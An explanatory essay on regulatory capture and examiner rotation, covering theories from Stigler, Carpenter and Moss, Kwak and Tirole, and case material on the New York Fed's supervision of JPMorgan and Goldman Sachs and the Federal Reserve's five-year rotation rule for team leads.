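# Independence and Expertise in Regulatory Oversight: Examiner Rotation, Capture and the Oversight of AI

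## Capture, expertise and rotation: the basic ideas

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator repeatedly acts in the interest of the industry it oversees rather than the public. Scholars have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, at first mostly in railways, broadcasting and other licensed trades, and governments have written many rules to prevent it. One such rule is rotation, which requires an inspector to move to another firm or site after a fixed number of years. The drawback is that the inspector takes away knowledge that a successor must rebuild. The same trade-off arises wherever outsiders find a business hard to understand, including in the oversight of banks, nuclear plants, aircraft makers, company accounts and, more recently, companies that develop AI.

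Suppose a bank examiner, an official who inspects banks, has spent six years at one large bank. The examiner knows which risk reports the bank's managers trust, who actually decides on large loans, and which problem the bank promised to fix three years ago and did not. Nobody else at the agency could learn all that quickly. But after so many meetings with the same managers, the examiner may now find their reasons convincing before checking them, even if nobody has done anything improper. The agency can keep the examiner there and risk lenient oversight, or send a replacement who will not know what to ask for.

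### What counts as capture

The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries acquire regulation and that the resulting rules, such as occupational licensing, mainly serve them. A rule that keeps competitors out is worth a great deal to each firm already in the market, while the higher prices cost each customer only a little. So the firms organise and most customers do not. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive*, an article from Georgetown Law, treats this failure as a variant of the collective action problem.

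Later researchers found captured agencies almost everywhere. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, objected that these researchers had diagnosed capture too readily. Stigler had recommended inferring a policy's purpose from its effects. But nearly every policy benefits someone, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some, whether or not those winners helped bring the policy about.

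Carpenter and Moss therefore set a stricter test. Regulation is captured only if it is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture must define the public interest in a way that others could refute, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry deliberately did something effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. Few cases pass, and even for the one they consider closest, the defunct Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to US airline routes, they found the proof of the industry's role incomplete. They are equally critical of treating a famous 1892 letter as evidence of capture. In it, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because, with age,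 it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter records an interested party's prediction and is weak evidence of how the commission behaved.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses a looser definition. Its *Large Bank Supervision* (2017), a review of the Federal Reserve, defines capture as a regulator serving private interests at the public's expense. One version of the definition still mentions actions by the interested parties, though it does not require intent. GAO added that, because of its oversight role, it was also concerned with supervision that drifts toward private interests for reasons unrelated to the industry's actions. It calls this wider category "threats to supervisory independence".

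In the case of the six-year examiner, if the bank's managers were merely pleasant and persuasive, Carpenter and Moss would not call the result capture, but GAO would still want to know about it. GAO's wider definition is more useful for writing staffing rules, because an agency has to decide how long to leave people in place well before anyone could prove what a bank intended. The strict test is safer for deciding why a regulator failed in the past, because regulators also make plain mistakes.

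Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves the public better off than with no regulation. It is strong when the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace the agency and its policy. Suppose supervision costs $1 billion a year and prevents $10 billion of losses. Capture is weak if deference to the banks cuts the prevented losses to $6 billion, and strong if it cuts them to $500 million. Stigler expected strong capture nearly everywhere. Carpenter and Moss expect weak capture to be common, and they write in their book's conclusion that there is no longer compelling evidence for the more extreme diagnoses. The distinction matters here because rotation is a remedy for weak capture, and there is little point in rotating the inspectors of an agency that should be closed.

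Industries' demands on regulators have also changed. In Stigler's account, firms wanted regulation because it kept out newcomers. Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for the opposite case, in which firms obtain softer rules or weak enforcement of existing ones. GAO treats capture in bank supervision as a problem of this kind. An examiner can rarely shut out a bank's competitors, but can quite easily decide that a finding is not worth writing up.

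Independence here means independence from the overseen firms, which an agency can have without political independence, and vice versa. The Federal Reserve funds itself without annual appropriations from Congress, which gives it some protection from legislators but does not determine how close its examiners are to the banks. Carpenter and Moss even suggest that corrosive capture inside an agency often results from greater independence from the legislature, because officials can then drift from what the law requires. Political control is also risky, because, as GAO notes, a bank in dispute with its supervisor may also be a large campaign donor, able to get politicians to pressure the supervisor.

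### Four channels of influence

The most obvious channel for capture is information asymmetry, where the firm knows more about its own operations than the overseer does. Regulators depend on firms for data and specialised knowledge, and GAO warns that they may be unable to view either sceptically. Firms can also exploit this gap. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, cites the idea of "information capture", in which interest groups overwhelm an agency by submitting large amounts of complicated material, all of which it must consider.

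An examiner who hopes for a better-paid job at a supervised bank may hesitate to challenge it, and a bank that hires former examiners gets people who can help it navigate the requirements. This movement of staff between overseers and firms is called the revolving door. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why a firm might prefer it to bribery. Bribes have to stay hidden, but everyone still at the agency can see a lenient former official get a good job and infer that leniency is rewarded.

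A third channel is cultural capture, in which regulators come to favour an industry through shared outlook, respect and relationships, without bribes or job offers. The main source for this idea is Kwak, a law professor, whose argument starts from experiments on how people treat members of their own group. Swiss army officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. People also favour those with higher status. In a bargaining game, players offered more money to people whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Kwak's last mechanism is the social network, through which regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they know and will meet again.

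All of this is common in bank supervision. The main regulator of a large US bank typically keeps a group of staff on the bank's premises, and people often move between regulators and the industry. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Kwak describes a visit in 2010 by the team setting up a new consumer protection bureau, when a bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the team. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the bank's regular regulator.

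Cultural capture is only one possible explanation. The experiments behind it involved soldiers, students and small stakes, so applying them to bank regulators is an analogy, though a plausible one. Kwak admits that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. In an earlier blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) described how hard it is to distinguish from ordinary ideology, because a regulator may favour light rules out of a sincere belief in markets that did not come from bankers. Exposure to industry also affects people differently. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which tends to attract people who already want to protect the environment. Whom an agency hires may therefore matter as much as how long it leaves them in one place.

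The fourth channel is money for the agency. Where firms pay fees to their regulator and can choose among regulators, the regulator risks losing income if firms leave. Kwak's example is the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US agency that seemed to court fee-paying institutions with the promise of lax regulation. It allowed one of them, IndyMac, to backdate injections of capital so that the bank looked better capitalised than it was. This channel can operate even when no individual examiner is friendly or ambitious, so rotating examiners will not address it.

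### Expertise as a protection

Three of these channels seem to be reasons to keep examiners at a distance from the firms they oversee. Information asymmetry is a reason for familiarity, because an overseer who cannot check what a firm says has to accept it. Suppose a bank submits a 400-page description of the model it uses to estimate losses. A new examiner may read every page without noticing that one assumption has become more generous since last year. An examiner who has been at the bank for six years remembers the old assumption and asks who changed it. The experienced examiner therefore supervises the bank more strictly, even though nobody would question the newcomer's independence.

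In a law review article, Reiss (2014) makes a broader defence of closeness. She argues that close relations can improve an agency's information, raise compliance and prevent unintended consequences, and that an adversarial relationship has drawbacks of its own. These benefits are real, but they depend on how the overseer uses the access, and better information helps the public only if the overseer is still prepared to act on it.

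*Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on AI regulation, points out that the people qualified to work in an industry are often the ones qualified to regulate it, which can lead to group-think about the risks. It favours a market of many private regulators, arguing that even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of them. That may be right about deliberate collusion, but such a market would do less to prevent group-think if all the regulators recruited from the same few companies.

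Staffing rules also affect two kinds of expertise very differently. Examiners can still use general expertise, such as knowing how derivatives work or how banks disguise bad loans, in their next posting, but firm-specific knowledge is useful mainly at the firm where they acquired it.

### The theory of rotation

The formal argument for rotation comes from economic models of collusion. Jean Tirole's 1986 model has a principal (an owner, or the public), an agent, and a supervisor who checks the agent's work. The supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it. An inspector who finds five faulty parts can report two but not seven, because the worker could demand to see all seven. The supervisor can therefore offer the agent silence in return for favours. In an extreme case, where the principal sees nothing except through the supervisor, freely traded favours make the reports worthless and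 the principal does better without a supervisor. Tirole allowed the payments to stand for respect or affection as well as money, so the reasoning extends to an examiner who simply likes the managers.

No court will enforce such a bargain. Each side keeps it because of what the other can do for them next time, and a simple repeated game shows how much depends on there being a next time. Let the inspector's silence be worth *G* to the firm each year, and let *c* be the smallest reward for which the inspector will risk discovery. The inspector stays silent first and the firm pays afterwards. A firm that refuses to pay saves *c* today but gets no more silence. If *p* is the chance that the same two parties will still be dealing with each other next year, and money next year counts as much as money now, the bargain can hold only when

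*c* ≤ *p* × *G*.

With silence worth $100,000 and a required reward of $60,000, the bargain can survive if *p* is 0.9 but collapses if *p* is 0.5. Rotation works by lowering *p*, and a known departure date should have a stronger effect. In the last year the firm has no reason to reward the inspector, so the inspector has no reason to stay silent. Both can foresee this a year earlier, so the bargain fails then too, and the same reasoning applies to every year before that. People seldom reason backwards so strictly, but the direction of the effect is clear enough. A short tour (the period one person spends overseeing one firm) removes many of the future dealings on which the favours depend.

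One can also change *G*. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, found that the threat of a regulator protecting producers leads to low-powered incentive schemes, under which a firm keeps less of any cost saving it makes. The firm then has less to gain from a regulator's silence about its true costs. In their model, an interest group also has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, where inefficiency is measured by how much more the industry knows than Congress does.

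That last result is a reason not to rely on rotation alone, because rotation tends to widen the gap in knowledge. Much of what a team knows about a firm is never written down, so a successor gets the reports but not the sense of which answers were evasive. A firm that knows when its examiner will leave may also postpone an awkward discussion until afterward. The harm depends on how long a newcomer takes to learn the firm, and any fixed limit, such as the Federal Reserve's five-year rule, rests on a guess about that.

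A short tour also does not end every relationship that could support a favour. The firm and the agency keep dealing with each other after the examiner leaves. If lenient examiners end up with good jobs at the bank, their successors can see it, so rotation does not remove the public signal that De Chiara and Schwarz describe. Rotation only partly addresses cultural capture. It breaks the examiner's tie to one set of managers, but the managers at the next bank went to similar schools and hold similar views. Rotation should therefore reduce loyalty to a firm more than sympathy for the industry.

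### The main alternatives

Other rules address the same problem. A cooling-off period bars officials from working for or dealing with certain parties, such as the firms they oversaw, for a time after they leave their posts. De Chiara and Schwarz find that deciding whether to allow such jobs based on what the official reported is usually more efficient than a blanket ban. A horizontal examination compares one issue, such as cyber-security, across several firms. It uses staff from outside the teams assigned to each firm, so that a second group sees what the resident team has grown used to. Random assignment prevents a firm from choosing its inspector and makes it harder for the two to plan on meeting again. Under independent payment, a common fund or a public body pays the inspector, so the firm can no longer reward a lenient report with more business.

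## The New York Fed, 2009–2014: deference to banks and a replaced JPMorgan team

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has had trouble both with examiners who deferred to the banks they oversaw and with examiners who did not yet know their bank. The New York Fed, one of twelve regional Reserve Banks, supervises many of the largest US banks under authority delegated by the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in Washington. After the financial crisis of 2008, it asked an outsider to study its failings and learned that its staff were too timid with the banks. Two years later it reorganised its supervision, replacing nearly the whole team at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, while one of the bank's offices was building up trades that would lose more than $6 billion.

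### The 2009 review

The outsider was David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School who had spent 24 years as an investment banker. William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, called him in the late spring of 2009. Beim (2014), in *Testimony of David O. Beim*, recalls that Dudley wanted to know what the New York Fed should change in its procedures or culture to foresee problems affecting all banks at once, and that he asked for complete candour.

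Beim worked through the summer with eight of the New York Fed's senior vice presidents, and the report consists largely of their words and those of the witnesses they called. He described it as "the Fed looking at itself" at a November 2014 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Regulatory Capture* (2015). Because the criticism came from inside, it is hard to dismiss as an outsider's prejudice. But interviews can establish that staff felt pressure to defer, not how many findings they softened because of it.

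Staff deferred both to the banks and to their own bosses. Officers treated their superiors as soldiers do, kept knowledge within their own departments and put great weight on consensus. A fear of speaking up came up very often, and ideas, in one phrase from the report, "get vetted to death". With the banks, supervisors were less aggressive in looking for problems and less forceful in following them up. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren read out a passage saying that supervisors had identified many potential issues in the years before the crisis but failed to act on them. Supervisors were even more deferential in good times, and Senator Sherrod Brown, who chaired the hearing, quoted one at the Fed who had found a bank earning $4 billion to $5 billion a quarter "very hard to challenge".

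The two habits probably reinforced each other. An examiner who wants to criticise a bank must first persuade a manager, and then perhaps several colleagues. If each asks for a little more evidence or gentler wording, the bank may receive a mild letter, or none, without lobbying anyone.

Beim's group recommended giving officers more incentives to disagree. It also wanted the New York Fed to hire independent thinkers and expert examiners who would ask awkward questions, even if some of them were disruptive colleagues. At the hearing, Robert Hockett, a Cornell law professor who had worked at the New York Fed, supported creating a department for contrarian thinking, provided that its head ranked with the other top deputies. Otherwise, he argued, everyone would treat its members as lovable eccentrics. The New York Fed's general counsel had talked to him about setting up such a department, but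 it had not happened, possibly because the staff were busy carrying out new financial legislation.

The report was confidential. It became public only because the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had created, subpoenaed it and posted it online.

In the 2014 testimony, Beim called the group's findings a "weak form" of regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss use "weak" and "strong" differently, according to how much of the public benefit survives. Beim's strong form is the kind Stigler described, in which firms gain from regulation. In his weak form, the rules burden firms but the regulator fails to enforce them strictly, which is close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Beim saw a great deal of this timidity but no evidence that the New York Fed put the banks' interests ahead of the public's. The 2009 findings therefore do not meet the strict test for capture,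 which also requires deliberate action by the industry, but they fit well within GAO's wider category of threats to supervisory independence.

Beim gave two main reasons for the timidity, apart from the wish to get on with one's bosses. The first was the hope of a better-paid job at a bank, which he urged Congress to address with a three-year ban on regulators joining the industry. The second was that regulators needed bankers to help them understand the banks. Around 1980, when Beim ran investment banking at Bankers Trust, a team from the New York Fed visited to learn about swaps, which were then a new kind of contract in which two parties exchange streams of payments. Beim spent several hours explaining them, but the team left with only an elementary grasp. Beim thought a regulator could demand any amount of data but could learn what the data meant only by talking to the people involved,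 who would volunteer little to someone confrontational.

If that is right, examiners show some deference in order to get information, and a ban on taking bank jobs would not remove it. Moving examiners around more often would not remove it either, because a newcomer needs more explanation from the bank than a veteran does and so has more reason to keep the bankers friendly.

### A new team at JPMorgan

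Dudley told the Senate Banking Committee that many of the changes the New York Fed then made came directly from Beim's recommendations. It moved more senior people into the posts that deal with the largest banks and hired specialists in particular risks and lines of business. Speaking up became a factor in examiners' annual performance reviews. Examination teams had to spend more time at headquarters, and the supervision department grew from 520 people to 700.

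Important decisions about the biggest banks also moved from New York to the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee, which was drawn from across the Federal Reserve. The New York Fed supplied only 3 of its 16 members. Dudley presented this as a safeguard against capture, because no single Reserve Bank could decide alone. Beim thought it a mistake to centralise authority when lower-level officers needed more of it. JPMorgan's managers would find it harder to win over a committee than a resident team, but the committee would know less about JPMorgan, and its priorities could displace the team's.

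*The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014), by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, gives the fullest account of how the reorganisation worked out at one bank. The office, an internal watchdog, interviewed more than 35 people and traced the supervision of JPMorgan from July 2004 to April 2012. According to American Banker's *N.Y. Fed Botched JPMorgan London Whale Scrutiny*, the office at first published only a four-page summary, saying the rest contained confidential supervisory findings. The full version has since come out with heavy redactions, many in the passages about what each team knew.

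Three teams supervised JPMorgan in succession during those years. In July 2011 the third team replaced the second, whose leader had taken over in January 2007. Only two members of the second team stayed on, and neither had worked on governance or market risk in the office that later lost the money. The new leader was more senior and had previously managed the New York Fed's relationship with JPMorgan. Some of the other new members had helped supervise the bank before, though generally not that office. Some were new to the New York Fed, and some had never supervised a bank.

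The new team had about six weeks to complete the transition, although members of the old team remained available for questions. Treasury & Risk, summarising a 2012 New York Times report, said the New York Fed replaced almost all of its roughly 40 examiners at JPMorgan over several months. The accounts are compatible if people arrived gradually and the formal handover was short, and in both cases nearly everyone changed at about the same time.

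Routine rotation normally replaces a team gradually. The New York Fed already required examiners to move to another institution after three to five years, but people under such a rule reach their limits at different times. If a team of ten loses two members a year, each newcomer can ask eight colleagues what the bank promised last spring. At JPMorgan, newcomers had only two such colleagues, and neither could have told them much about the office that mattered. The New York Fed also made the change to get more senior and more specialised supervisors, not to enforce a limit on tours. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether ordinary rotation does harm, but much better evidence of how badly a team can fare when almost nobody remains to teach the newcomers.

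### The reviews that never took place

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost the money. Its main job was to invest deposits that the bank had not lent out, mostly in safe securities. From 2007 it also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that transfer the risk of a borrower defaulting from one party to another. The portfolio was very profitable for a while, bringing in about $1 billion in 2009. The net face value of its contracts grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end of that year and $157 billion by the end of March 2012.

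On 6 April 2012 the press reported the size of the positions and nicknamed the trader behind them the "London Whale". Losses passed $6 billion by the end of the year. JPMorgan still earned $21.3 billion in 2012, so its solvency was never in danger. But the affair exposed serious weaknesses in its risk management.

Two regulators split responsibility for watching the office. The trading took place in JPMorgan's national bank, whose main regulator is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury. The New York Fed supervised the group as a whole. By law, it had to rely on the OCC as far as possible, and under Federal Reserve guidance it was supposed to discuss with the OCC any risks it noticed in the national bank.

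In July 2008 the second team planned a "discovery review" of the office's trading with the bank's own money. Such reviews examine an unfamiliar activity to fill a gap in the supervisors' knowledge. The following month the Federal Reserve group that then coordinated large-bank supervision told teams to reconsider their priorities. The JPMorgan team replaced the review with continuous monitoring, which means meeting managers and reading the bank's reports, and is a much vaguer task than an examination. Several New York Fed staff did not know what it should produce, and one said the concept could mean "20 different things to 20 different people".

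The next proposal came in August 2009 from a horizontal examination staffed by the New York Fed, the Chicago Fed and the Board. The examiners recommended a full-scope examination of the Chief Investment Office because its market risk unit had just replaced much of its staff. Horizontal examinations are meant to provide this kind of second look, and the target was sensible. But the New York Fed's JPMorgan team did not plan the examination, and the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General could find no document explaining why. The Inspector General thought the New York Fed had relied too heavily on a review that JPMorgan's internal auditors had finished before the recommendation.

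In September 2010 the team itself proposed examining the office's governance, risk appetite and risk management. That December the operating arm of the new coordinating committee asked teams to revisit their 2011 plans, and this examination did not take place either.

The second proposal lapsed at about the time Beim was hearing that supervisors identified problems and then did not pursue them. The inspector general gave explanations for the missed reviews that were more ordinary than deference. The first was a staff shortage. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies in September 2008, so the New York Fed needed two new teams, and the JPMorgan team was also busy with the bank's takeover of Bear Stearns. JPMorgan looked healthier than its rivals, which made it hard for its supervisors to argue for more people. The second explanation was weak control over planning, which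 allowed reviews to be dropped without a clear record of why.

The third was the 2011 reorganisation and the knowledge lost in it. The inspector general's account is not quite consistent on this point. The reviews proposed in 2008 and 2009 had lapsed well before the new team arrived, so the reorganisation could at most have affected the examination proposed for 2011. When the New York Fed objected, the inspector general replied that the report did not blame the reorganisation for the "cancellation" of any examination.

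The change of team made it unlikely that anyone would revive the reviews. The two teams held a transition meeting about the Chief Investment Office but did not discuss the fact that the 2008 and 2009 reviews had never happened. An examiner who had been there longer might have remembered that the office was overdue for a proper review, but the new team had no such memory.

The New York Fed never told the OCC about the proposed reviews, although the two agencies' teams at JPMorgan shared office space. If it had, the OCC might have reminded the Fed's new team about them. New York Fed staff described the relationship as "tense" and spoke of turf battles, and the OCC had once refused to let them join its own examination of the Chief Investment Office. The OCC was also concentrating on the office's much larger investment portfolio, not on the derivatives. The inspector general thought that a team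 too short of staff to do a review itself had even more reason to talk to the other agency. That seems right, since a conversation would have taken little staff time.

### What the new team did not know

A senior OCC examiner told the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General that it had taken about 18 months to become knowledgeable about JPMorgan, even on a team that already knew the bank. This is one person's estimate for one exceptionally complicated firm. But most of the New York Fed's new examiners had no such team to join, and news of the trades broke only nine months after they took over.

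Another OCC interviewee said that the New York Fed had in effect reset its supervision. Before the summer of 2011, its staff held detailed meetings with JPMorgan. The new team needed high-level, introductory meetings, so the OCC had to arrange separate ones to continue at the earlier level of detail. A senior New York Fed official added that some of the newcomers struggled to tell which problems to report to their own management. That judgement depends on knowing what is normal at a particular bank.

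The team was handicapped by its workload as well as by lost knowledge. From November 2011 until February or March 2012, nearly the same months in which the derivatives portfolio tripled, it was busy with the Federal Reserve's annual review of whether large banks had enough capital to withstand heavy losses. An experienced team would have had to do the same review. The review was useful, since it indicated that JPMorgan could survive losses about four and a half times as large as those the office went on to make. But Federal Reserve employees learned from the press how significant the trading was.

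JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office also had a new chief risk officer, appointed in January 2012, who spent the next three months settling in while the office breached several of its risk measures. Senior risk managers elsewhere in the bank told Senate investigators that they had not known about the portfolio's 2011 trades at the time. Even long-serving examiners would have been dealing with poorly informed managers.

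The inspector general said that nobody could predict whether any of the missed examinations would have found the weaknesses behind the losses. There is considerable doubt about the first two, because they would have taken place years before the trades that went wrong. The examination proposed in 2010 was more likely to find them because it would have covered risk management. JPMorgan later admitted that its limits on the derivatives portfolio had not been detailed enough, and added 25 new ones. Examiners might well have noticed that gap, though the bank may not have fixed it in time.

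Expertise in market risk and modelling was scarce, so both the old team and the new one also relied heavily on a few members for it. When investigators asked about the Chief Investment Office, staff repeatedly referred them to the same person. Under the Federal Reserve's manual, examiners should check whether a bank could cope with losing its key people, but the inspector general found no equivalent guidance for supervisory teams.

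This matters for the design of handovers. A rule that a certain share of a team must stay would have done little good at JPMorgan if the wrong people stayed, and the two who stayed in 2011 were the wrong ones for this purpose. One official suggested staggering future departures, so that people leaving would have longer to pass on what they knew. The inspector general recommended guidance on changing teams and better ways of searching old supervisory records, and suggested succession planning and job shadowing to reduce dependence on key people. Job shadowing may be the most valuable of these, because it lets a newcomer watch how an experienced examiner reacts to an evasive answer.

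### How the Federal Reserve replied

The Board's supervision division accepted much of this. It agreed that team changes were important at the most complex firms and that a study of best practices could improve how they were handled. But it pointed out that the resident team was not solely responsible for the largest banks, because experts from across the Federal Reserve did much of the work. It conceded that its records had been hard to search and described a move from old databases to a system with searchable labels. Staff now also had to record the reason for cancelling any review they had committed to. The division promised only to consider whether to issue guidance on dependence on key people.

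The New York Fed disputed more, arguing that the inspector general was substituting its own priorities for those of the supervisors, and that the OCC had repeatedly given assurances that the Chief Investment Office had a well-functioning control framework. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General replied that it had not judged the priorities, and that the New York Fed's own reasons for planning the reviews were grounds for questioning those assurances. The inspector general's second point is the stronger one, because the New York Fed had twice planned to look into the office, and had heard from colleagues elsewhere that it should, so it can hardly say it had no cause for doubt.

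Dudley made a similar argument to the Senate Banking Committee. He said that the 2009 recommendation had never come to him for approval, that the staff had been overstretched, and that the OCC had accepted primary responsibility for the trading. Most importantly, he said, JPMorgan had enough capital to absorb the losses without cutting its lending. This is a fair defence of the new capital rules, but it does little to defend the examiners, since capital requirements exist partly to cover what examiners miss.

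### The recordings from Goldman Sachs

By the time of the hearing, the senators had other reasons to doubt that the New York Fed had changed. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, had joined in November 2011 as one of the new specialists, covering legal and compliance matters at Goldman Sachs. In January 2012 she began secretly recording meetings with colleagues. The New York Fed fired her seven months after hiring her, following a dispute in which she refused to withdraw an unfavourable finding about Goldman. The news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made the recordings public in September 2014.

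One part of the recordings concerned a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander. Michael Silva, the New York Fed's senior official at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady" and believed it was meant to make Santander's capital look stronger than it was. As Beim describes the recordings, Silva told colleagues he would press Goldman hard but was very timid when the time came.

Dudley told the Senate Banking Committee that the New York Fed had examined the deal thoroughly. Its lawyers judged the deal legal, the Bank of Spain did not object, and the supervisors concluded that it did not threaten Goldman's reputation enough to endanger the bank. The supervisors also made Goldman correct any impression that the Federal Reserve had approved the deal. When Warren asked whether anyone had warned the European banking authority, whose capital standards she thought Santander was trying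 to get around, Dudley did not know.

The finding Segarra refused to withdraw was about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. According to Dudley, she maintained that Goldman had no such policy, while Silva and other senior supervisors thought it had one and wanted her to investigate whether it was any good. Reasonable people could disagree about this, and her superiors may have been right. The New York Fed says that the firing had nothing to do with her supervision of Goldman. A court dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on the merits, and she appealed. But whatever the reason for the firing, her colleagues could see that an examiner who had refused to give way no longer worked there, which was unlikely to encourage the outspokenness that Beim had recommended.

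The recordings also touched on JPMorgan, where a new team took over in 2011. ProPublica's *Secret Tapes Hint at Turmoil in New York Fed Team Monitoring JPMorgan* explains that each new risk specialist reported to both the manager of the specialty and the senior New York Fed official at the bank. Specialists in the same field at different banks met every week to compare notes. In principle this was a good protection against capture, because a specialist whose boss at the bank had grown too comfortable with it could turn to someone outside the team.

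The arrangement led to quarrels over who was in charge. A New York Fed manager told Segarra that the leadership of the JPMorgan team would not let examinations begin until it understood every issue itself, which "grinds everything to a halt". The manager also said that the legal specialist there had no access to anything. A former examiner told ProPublica that all meetings and document requests had to go through the head of the team. The New York Fed's head of supervision heard complaints about the arrangement in January 2012. By the middle of the year a number of the JPMorgan specialists were trying to transfer, and several had left by December. The team had started with little knowledge of the bank, and it lost some of what it had learned when they left.

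These accounts are mostly second-hand. Neither the manager nor the former examiner worked on the JPMorgan team, and the team's head did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment. Beim thought the story sounded like another example of weak-form capture, but the evidence does not establish that. A boss who insists on approving every request may be protecting the bank or may just like control, and the specialists' complaints fit either explanation.

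Dudley's main objection to the Goldman recordings was that the public had heard about 10 minutes out of 46 hours. This is reasonable, because neither the journalists nor Segarra chose the excerpts at random. The excerpts are too few to show how often the New York Fed gave way to Goldman. They are stronger evidence of deference to superiors, since several examiners in different teams made the same complaint to the head of supervision in person. Their openness is perhaps a small sign of progress since 2009.

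The old habits could well have survived the change of staff, because there was much less turnover among the people the examiners answered to than among the examiners themselves. Silva had been at the New York Fed for about 20 years and was one of the eight senior vice presidents who had worked on Beim's report. The head of the new JPMorgan team had joined in 1997. Both could have learned how the New York Fed did things without a long posting at one bank, and they would not have forgotten it on moving to another. Hockett had seen no sign of capture while working at the New York Fed, but had not worked in supervision and had heard several stories very like Segarra's from friends.

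Repeating the 2009 interviews, this time with the new staff, would have been an easy way to collect better evidence. Warren proposed this at the hearing, and Beim was willing. Dudley, who had not spoken to Beim in the five years since the report, said he would think about it.

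## The Federal Reserve's five-year rotation rule and the FDIC's missing one

The Federal Reserve requires the head of each supervisory team at a large bank to rotate out after five years. This is a much milder measure than the almost complete change of team at JPMorgan in 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, has a similar limit for the examiners who lead its inspections of large banks. It has no limit for its case managers, the regional officials who review those examiners' reports and can change them. GAO wants the FDIC to consider adding one, but the FDIC disagrees.

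### Who has to move

In 2017 GAO reported that all the Reserve Banks rotate the managers of supervisory teams every five years, so that "fresh eyes" review each firm. GAO uses "managers" only for the one official who heads each dedicated supervisory team, the staff assigned to a single large bank.

The Federal Reserve Board's *LISCC Program Office of the Operating Committee Operating Manual* (2025), an internal handbook named after the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee, says team leads face "maximum time in role limitations" and cites an internal letter, AD 18-8. To comply, a Reserve Bank may move a lead without advertising the job. The hiring section mentions no time limit for any other post, so the limit does not cover deputies, ordinary team members or specialists who work across several banks. Individual Reserve Banks can be stricter. Before 2011, for example, the New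 York Fed rotated ordinary examiners too.

A similar rule applies to other large banks, one tier down. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that the Federal Reserve "generally" requires the central point of contact, its lead official for the bank, to rotate every five years. The word "generally" implies that exceptions are possible, and a Reserve Bank might well want one if a lead's five years ran out during a crisis.

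The clear advantage of limiting only the lead's time is that the person whose leniency would help a bank most leaves on a known date, while the deputies, typically two, can stay. The Federal Reserve Board's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025), a companion handbook on examinations, says team members should maintain "deep knowledge" of their firm's strategy, risks and controls. But a new lead has to rely at first on the staff who stay, and a deputy who has spent ten years at one bank may be closer to its managers than the old lead ever was.

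The rule is also easier to follow in some cities than in others. In 2017 the program for the largest institutions covered 13 firms, and the New York Fed supervised nine of them. A lead there could move from Goldman Sachs to Citigroup and still use most of what they knew about trading and funding. The Richmond Fed supervised only Bank of America, and the San Francisco Fed only Wells Fargo. A lead in either place presumably had to take a different kind of job or relocate, so the Reserve Bank could lose general expertise as well as knowledge of one firm.

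### The handover

The Federal Reserve has tried to reduce the loss of knowledge when staff move. Under the Federal Reserve Board's manual, a departing employee fills in a template listing unresolved problems at the bank, the people responsible for them, regular meetings, and contacts at the bank and at other agencies. The manager discusses the completed template with the employee and saves it for the successor. An experienced colleague coaches each newcomer, meeting with them every week or two for the first three months. Newcomers usually wait a month before leading work that involves dealing directly with a firm.

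This improves on the 2011 handover at JPMorgan, where the departing team did not mention that two planned reviews had never happened. A list of unfinished work would probably have included them. But suspicions are harder to pass on, and the template has no obvious place for them. A month is also short compared with the 18 months one OCC examiner needed to become knowledgeable about JPMorgan.

The introductory program is mainly for ordinary staff, and the manual only recommends it for people who manage others. Team leads, who must rotate, therefore don't have to take it. They are also not among the posts for which the program plans successors every year, although their departures are the easiest to predict. The Reserve Banks, which recruit the leads, may do this planning themselves.

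When someone leaves to join a bank, the Federal Reserve restricts their access to confidential information as soon as they give notice, so their manager has to complete the template for them. This precaution is sensible, but it is likely to make these handovers the worst ones. A lead who rotates to another team still works for the Federal Reserve, so their successor can call them.

### Other checks on the team

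Rotation does little about a lead examiner who becomes too friendly with a bank in the second year. The Federal Reserve has other ways to catch this, in addition to its rules on financial conflicts and on examiners taking jobs at banks.

A horizontal examination covers several banks. According to the Federal Reserve Board's examination manual, the same group of examiners may visit every bank, or a different group may visit each one with the same questions. A single group should be better at exposing leniency, because examiners who have just seen other banks' controls know what good ones look like. The manual suggests horizontal examinations for new activities and for areas where supervisors know little.

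In both versions, the manual recommends including people from the team that supervises the bank, who can explain what is specific to that bank. The team's leaders also sign and send the resulting letter, and at least one of them normally belongs to the group that approves its wording. Outsiders can add a finding that the team missed or avoided, but the team remains involved throughout.

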